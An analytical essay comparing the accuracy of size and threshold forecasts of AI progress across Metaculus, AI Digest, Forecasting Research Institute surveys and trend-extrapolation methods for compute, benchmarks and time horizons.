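Continuous forecasts look worse in a tournament on AI progress. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for good forecasts. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. In an analysis published by Open Philanthropy (2023), Javier Prieto examined the 69 of 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023, using Metaculus's weighted forecast at the time each question closed.

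The average log score was 0.701, on a scale where higher is better and a flat distribution scores zero. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance.

The 70% figure is not as bad as it sounds, because even an honest forecaster scores worse than a flat distribution when the outcome lands in one of the tails. For the calibrated bell curve with a standard deviation of 17% of the range, this would happen about one time in five. The low average score is more worrying, though log scores from different sets of questions are a poor measure of relative skill. Some of the tournament's questions closed about two years before they resolved, so forecasters could not correct their forecasts during that time. This may not explain the result, however, because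 Prieto found no relationship within the tournament between accuracy and the time from closing to resolution.

Prieto also looked for bias by checking where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased and calibrated, outcomes would be spread evenly over the percentiles. Outcomes were spread evenly for the tournament as a whole, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could have been chance.

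Prieto doubted that these results show AI passing tests faster than expected while the inputs to it grow more slowly. One of the compute measures was the total power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the leading ones had no graphics processors, the chips that developers normally use to train AI. Slow growth on that list is therefore weak evidence of how much compute is available for training language models. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

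The finding on benchmarks is more relevant to safety policies, because it concerns what models can do. A developer that relied on those forecasts to schedule its safeguards would have tended to start late. But most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and forecasters may have changed their expectations since.

Many of the forecasts were also much too narrow. When forecasters expected too much progress, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of their distribution more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would be four times as common as those below the 10th. Prieto looked for near misses among the largest errors, such as a record-breaking paper that appeared a day before the deadline, and found none. Accuracy was unrelated to the number of forecasters, but every question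 had between 25 and 100, which may already have been enough.

In an appendix, Open Philanthropy also describes a smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which strong forecasters and AI safety experts answered both kinds of question. Of the 34 questions with an answer, 11 were continuous, and their average log score was 1.766. The continuous AI questions in the later Metaculus tournament averaged only 0.701. The difference could come from the forecasters, the questions or the period, but it shows that using continuous questions doesn't guarantee a good score.

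The other 23 questions in the series were binary, and their average log score was 0.246. Continuous questions allow much higher log scores, so this lower average does not mean the binary forecasts were worse. The scores measure improvement on a baseline. On a binary question, the baseline gives the correct answer 50%, so even a forecaster who gives it 100% only doubles the baseline. On a continuous question, the baseline is a flat distribution, and a narrow distribution around the right value can be many times as high at that point. Prieto found no bias in either set and only very weak evidence that the binary forecasts were too cautious.

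### Newer results by question type

There seems to be no newer Metaculus analysis that compares binary and continuous forecasts on AI questions alone. Its more recent results separate the question types, but they compare AI forecasters with people on questions about many topics, including elections and petrol prices. Metaculus runs these tournaments, now called FutureEval, to measure how close AI bots come to matching its "Pros", a team of ten people with excellent forecasting records. The bots search for news, ask language models for a forecast and submit the result without human help.

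The early rounds had only binary questions. According to Wilson and Bash's report for Metaculus, the first round with numeric and multiple-choice questions was in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus published separate scores for the three question types for the following quarter and for the spring 2026 round. The scores below compare the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of the Pros. A negative score means the bots did worse.

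| Question type | April to June 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.47 (21 questions) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |

For a binary question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *p* is the Pros'. An average of −14.8 means the bots typically gave the correct answer about 14% less probability than the Pros did. In 2026 the difference was 2 or 3%.

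In 2025 the bots trailed the Pros by more on numeric questions than on binary ones. By spring 2026 they were slightly ahead of the Pros on numeric questions and still slightly behind on binary ones. This reversal suggests that numeric questions are not inherently harder for AI forecasters, but it could easily be luck, since each round had only 21 numeric questions. Metaculus did not calculate confidence intervals for the numeric scores and told readers not to give the comparison much weight.

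These scores can't show which type of question people find easier, because they only compare the bots with the Pros. If both did equally badly on numeric questions, the score would be zero. The subjects also differ between question types here too. The binary examples in Metaculus' spring report are whether OpenAI would file to go public and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. The numeric examples are how many cars Tesla would deliver and what petrol would cost, both of which have long published histories. Some multiple-choice questions are size forecasts divided into bands, such as one about where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record.

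Some details of the scoring also helped the bots on numeric questions. The submission system rejects any distribution that puts almost no probability inside the allowed range, so the bots were not penalized for their worst answers. The score depends on the height of the curve at the outcome, and some bot makers found that they could gain points by putting all the probability in narrow spikes on whole numbers. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution". Human forecasters know, for example, that the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month will be a whole number, but they draw their curves on a screen and can't easily make the spikes. When Metaculus discovered this, it converted questions to a different format so that bots would not get credit for the spikes.

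Across all question types, the bots have almost caught up with the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck.

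## How did the same people do when they made both kinds of forecast?

In the Metaculus analysis, the binary and continuous questions differed in both topic and who answered them. Asking the same people both kinds of question removes the second difference. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey that did this from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 participants forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They could answer as many of the eleven questions as they liked. Five were about benchmark scores, four about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue, and one about public concern.

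Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They were probably more prone than most forecasters to overestimate progress in 2025.

### Five benchmark scores

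RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. The other four benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model completes. SWE-bench Verified tests fixing software, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests simple office tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
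|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 33 points | 26 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 36 points | 48 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38 points | 39 points |

On the four percentage benchmarks, the average gain was 40 points, and the median forecasts implied a gain of 33. The forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40, so their error was about 75% smaller than that baseline's. That baseline is easy to beat, though, when companies are competing to raise the scores.

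The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Of the few dozen people who explained their answers, some thought the tasks were too hard for models and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. But the 82% came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks, as Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

The size of the gains depends on which starting scores are used. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and reported 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. From those baselines, the forecast gain on FrontierMath falls to 16 points and the actual gain is 17. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast gain is 16 points and the actual gain only 9. However, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland did not count o3's SWE-bench score in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), because OpenAI had taken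 the best of five attempts at each problem and the survey allowed only one. They also learned later that a US government institute had already measured 45% on Cybench, ten points above the figure they gave participants. From that baseline, the actual gain was 37 points, and the median forecast implied a gain of only 17.

The FrontierMath forecast also benefited from luck. Eli Lifland, in his account of the leaderboard, counts 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median was around 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because the two groups erred in opposite directions. If the survey had opened a month later, its median would have been about 50%.

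Two of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score is for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought newer models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores from the start and end of the year come from different versions of the test.

Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 684 valid ranges for benchmarks, 81% contained the result, with the share varying from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. These ranges cover only five outcomes, which is too few to establish calibration, but they show no sign of the severe overconfidence that Open Philanthropy found in its tournament.

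### Revenue and public concern

The same people did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result.

An outdated starting point explains part of the miss. The survey gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of Epoch AI's estimate would have been about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, faster than the doubling or tripling that many participants had extrapolated.

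But they overestimated public concern. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. Both were size forecasts, like the ones for benchmarks, so asking for a quantity doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's framework at the time rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. The survey asked whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

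| Question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions provide almost no evidence that the forecasters were worse at these than at benchmarks, where their results were good. If the events were independent and the median probabilities were exactly right, those probabilities would still score this badly or worse about 40% of the time.

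The average also depends on how the organisers handled one question. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected the biological question to end without an answer, like the one on persuasion. They later resolved it as "yes". Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original wording by giving novices meaningful help. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14, and the forecasters would have looked quite good.

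Even a much larger set of such scores would be hard to compare with the benchmark results, because when the threshold is at a forecaster's median, the Brier score is the same however far the median was from the actual result. The survey's best benchmark forecast was on FrontierMath. A forecaster whose median was 40% would have to answer 50% when asked whether the best score would pass 40%. The best score passed it by 0.7 points, which would give the forecaster a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who shared the survey's median on Cybench, its worst forecast, would also answer 50% on whether the score would pass 62%, and would also get 0.25, despite missing the actual score by 20 points.

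A distant threshold produces the opposite problem. On Metaculus, 293 people forecast *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved no. Someone who expected a score of 20% and someone who expected 60% could both have put the chance below 5% and earned nearly perfect Brier scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Size forecasts look far worse in a tournament with a longer horizon. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and related trends, and to try to persuade one another. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts had been unusually accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

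Three of those questions were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems performed at that level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

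| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On a nearly continuous scale, the probability of any exact score is close to zero, so the benchmark figures must be the probability of a score at least as high as the one models achieved. The Olympiad figure is the probability of a gold medal by the time one was achieved. These differ from ordinary threshold forecasts because the thresholds are, in effect, the actual outcomes, which nobody knew in 2022.

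With thresholds drawn this way, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average 50%. If they were scored as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters would get a very poor Brier score of 0.82, but even a calibrated forecaster would average 0.33.

If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give them an average probability as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% only about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. The real odds are less extreme because the same rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes. Still, both groups clearly expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were more confident of it.

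They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat the trend line. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for the AI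 benchmarks, so the overall results don't show how forecasters did on the AI questions alone. Still, a forecasting panel should have to show that it can beat a trend line before anyone gives its forecasts much weight.

### One forecaster's record

Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey, and her review of her own answers doesn't match the group's pattern. She registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was nearly the same as the group's and just as wrong. In her size forecasts, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she thought she had done fine on her threshold forecasts, which were about OpenAI's risk ratings. Again, there were only a handful of each kind.

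For 2026, Cotra made size forecasts and ten yes-or-no predictions about tasks. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20, and she added a little in case the recent, faster pace continued. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra concluded that 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100. The best models' horizon has since reached about a work week, near her original 80th-percentile forecast of 40 hours.

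Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been more accurate so far. The top score was 154 when she predicted 169 for the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. She made both forecasts on the same day, and both extended a trend. But the time horizon grows exponentially, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in hours.

She made her ten task predictions in pairs, giving the easier task about an 80% chance of being done by the end of 2026 and the harder one about 20%. If she was calibrated, AI would manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her tally as of 13 August. Among the easier tasks, models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and they could probably make a simple visual novel. A coherent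 four-minute video seemed likely by December. She couldn't tell whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, and the two AI models she used to help with the scoring gave different answers.

Only one of the harder tasks had arguably been done. AI agents had proved results good enough for a leading mathematics journal, but some readers doubted that an agent could write the paper. Agents had not done any of the other tasks, such as planning a wedding for 100 guests.

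This is very close to what a calibrated forecaster would expect. If four easier tasks and one harder one end as "yes", Cotra's Brier score will be 0.16, the expected score for those probabilities. Yet she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A yes-or-no record with a single deadline does not show whether AI first completed a task in January or December, so it can look well calibrated even when the forecaster has misjudged the pace.

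### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to collect forecasts every month from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. Many of its questions have deadlines years away, but forecasters have already done badly on a few short-term ones.

In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, after the survey had closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But as a reader pointed out below the post, the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers, and each further problem would add almost seven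 points.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. We can extend the growth implied by each group's first answer to get a date for eight hours, then compare it with the date the group gave directly.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Eight hours at that pace | Median date for eight hours |
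|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups gave a later date than their size forecast suggests, and the public's was a decade later. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because a person can expect progress to slow down, and each group's two medians may come from different people. But the public's answers are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens from about eight months to about seven years as soon as 2026 ends. It seems more likely that many people gave a date without working out what their size forecast implied. Surveys of AI researchers found a similar inconsistency between people asked for probabilities by given years and people asked for years at given probabilities.

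Both answers now look too slow. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If that horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon has been doing, it would reach eight hours in about October 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts as a member of the panel. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and by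 October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd's size and threshold forecasts were both too low, and he gives related reasons for the two errors. He hadn't expected benchmark scores to rise so quickly, and he had thought there would be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

Interim results like these make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. A forecast of the best score by the end of December can prove too low in April, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic has already proved too low, because the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may still turn out to be too high. AI Digest's second annual survey, which closed in January 2026, also covers the whole year,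 so it can't be scored fairly until the year ends.

### Errors that appear in both forms

When these forecasters were wrong about the pace of AI progress in one kind of forecast, they were usually wrong in the other too. Todd and the LEAP panel underestimated progress in both. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated benchmark scores and expected AI to win an Olympiad gold later than it did. Both kinds of forecast depend on beliefs about how fast AI is improving, so an error in those beliefs affects both.

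*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, made numerical predictions and also described what AI systems would be able to do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed the first year and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Most of the descriptions were on pace. That might mean they were better at predicting events than amounts, but descriptions are also easier to grade generously, and they were grading their own work.

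Accuracy seems to depend more on how far ahead people were forecasting, and whether they had recent data to extend, than on the form of the forecast. The AI Digest group had fresh benchmark scores and was forecasting about a year ahead, and it did well on most benchmarks. But it had an outdated figure for revenue and missed by almost half. The 2022 forecasts began before the release of ChatGPT and covered up to three years. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that they improved once he trusted the newer trend.

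None of this shows whose forecasts to believe about more distant thresholds. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to match human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer could use these results to find good forecasters of next year's benchmark scores, but not to decide whose estimate to trust for a dangerous ability that might be five years away.

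## How predictable are compute, benchmark trends and the jump to the next model?

In the 2022 tournament, even the combined forecasts of 169 people did no better than extending the current trend. A trend line also costs less than a panel of forecasters, and anyone can check how it was drawn. Its accuracy depends heavily on what is being predicted. Developers can predict the training loss of a planned model closely, and outsiders can predict computing power fairly well. Benchmark scores are harder to predict, and a new model can be several months ahead of the trend.

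### Training compute and the laws that use it

Forecasters predict compute from a list of models with their release dates and estimated training compute. The raw numbers curve steeply upward, so forecasters take logarithms and fit a straight line. If the line rises by *g* a year on a base-10 scale, compute multiplies by 10^*g* each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, which makes *g* about 0.6 to 0.7. At that rate, compute grows tenfold every 17 to 20 months.

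The compute used in the largest training run doesn't follow the trend smoothly. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute had grown 4.5 times a year from there, a 10^26 model would have come out by the middle of 2024. But the largest 2024 model in Epoch AI's database was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, and the first two models above 10^26 came out in early 2025, at least six months later than forecast.

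Governments have written compute thresholds into their rules. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed these thresholds. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 40% of it goes into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different random inputs to get a median and a 90% interval for each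 year.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025 Epoch AI's count was about 30, close to the pace needed to reach 45 by December, but a few months is a short test. The method's intervals also contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning chose their assumptions using data from those years, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

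The legal threshold and the forecast are both measured in FLOP, so the chance of crossing the threshold follows almost directly from the forecast, without a separate judgement about whether a model is dangerous. The median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the 5th percentile is zero, so the chance that at least one model passes 10^27 by then is between 50% and 95%. For 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027, even the 95th percentile is zero, so the chance is at most 5%.

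The forecast still depends on uncertain inputs. The growth rate of 4.1 combines an estimate of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3, using weights that Kumar and Manning call subjective. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the counts are too low. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP also differs from the number the law covers, because some models are available only outside Europe, and companies that modify a covered model may have legal duties too. If the threshold instead covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year.

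### From compute to loss and benchmark scores

A scaling law connects compute to loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is training compute and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer trains a series of small models in the same way, measures their losses, fits *a*, *b* and *c*, and then puts in the compute planned for the large model.

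According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those predictions worked well for most groups of problems, but OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. GPT-4 also did well on a reasoning task where models had been getting steadily worse as they got larger.

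People outside a company can't usually see its small training runs, so they predict benchmark scores from public information. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so they use an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*)).

Here *x* can be the logarithm of compute, the release date or a general measure of capability. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-curves of this kind to thousands of downloadable models, setting each curve so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute would score below it. With 10^24 FLOP, for example, a developer could expect to reach about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. They also checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for models released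 in the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models beat the old curve more often than the expected 2%, especially in the earliest comparison.

That accuracy is good, but the problem was easier because these comparisons covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. They show how well a curve applies to new models of a familiar size, not to larger ones. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect. The S-curves had an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points on new models, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute.

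Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested methods for predicting the best models' benchmark scores. The most accurate method fitted a straight line from release date to a general capability score, then an S-curve from that score to the benchmark score. The capability score was the first principal component of several benchmarks, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. The method's typical error on later models in a set of 38 was about 8 percentage points. Replacing the capability score with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, raised the error to 9.5 points. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release date gave an error of 12.5 points. The worst method, which used compute to predict Arena ratings and those ratings to predict benchmark scores,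 had an error of almost 20 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so we can learn little from these figures about forecasts a year ahead.

In February 2025, they did publish forecasts for about a year ahead, using release dates and Arena ratings. AI Digest's survey had closed the month before, so we can compare this trend method's forecasts with those of survey respondents who had similar information.

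| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

The trend was slightly more accurate than the people on both percentage benchmarks, but far less accurate on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low, because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the models it tested. Such effort can raise scores a lot. For example, the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

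They used the same curves to forecast when models would cross thresholds. Their best guess for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score about a year before the best guess. The interval included the actual date, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use for deciding when to start a one-year project.

### Extending a time horizon

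Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters fit a straight line to their logarithms. If the horizon is *h*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Forecasters estimate how many months it will take to reach a threshold by multiplying the number of doublings needed by *d*.

The result is very sensitive to *d*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. On that trend, agents would manage week-long projects in the late 2020s. They could do so by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent pace continued, and this faster forecast proved right.

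The same choice makes an even larger difference to forecasts further ahead. A 40-hour horizon must double about twice to reach a work month of 167 hours, and between five and six times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. It would reach those lengths in about 7 and 20 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in about 14 and 40 months if it doubles every seven months.

A forecaster can show some of this uncertainty by refitting the line many times. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, does this with 10,000 random resamples of the models and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. These ranges show how much the dates depend on which models are in the sample, but not how much they depend on METR's choice of tasks. The fit also omits the newest and most capable models, because they are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable readings.

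Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR usually assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better. They don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but part of the early growth needed less improvement than METR's chart suggests.

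Growth in time horizons could also slow because growth in compute slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that if investment in compute also produces better algorithms, the steady growth of both compute and time horizons implies that their growth rates rise and fall together. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, which grows more slowly than in the past, they forecast that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple trend line predicts. Their model assumes that AI can't speed up software progress without more compute. If it can, that is the main reason to expect the horizon to arrive earlier than the trend line predicts.

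### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. Its basic equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because the fit covers all the models and benchmarks at once, two models can get comparable values without having taken the same benchmarks, as long as other models connect them.

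Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an *α* of 0.15. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 should score 82%, and a model at 160 should score 95%. Near 50%, an error of two percentage points in the score changes the estimated capability by about half an index point, and near 95% by about three points. The estimate will therefore be uncertain for a new model whose capability exceeds the difficulty of nearly all its tests. Even in November 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro a capability estimate of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

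Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method with different data. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't interchangeable. To estimate the error, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with a different kind of benchmark.

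### How far above the trend was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking ability. Nine days later it released a smaller model, Claude Opus 4.7. In that model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, well within the measurement error.

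If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line when it came out two months earlier, Mythos Preview gained about eight points on it, which would normally take seven months. That is the five months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the line plus the two months between the releases. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the gain at about six months of progress in two.

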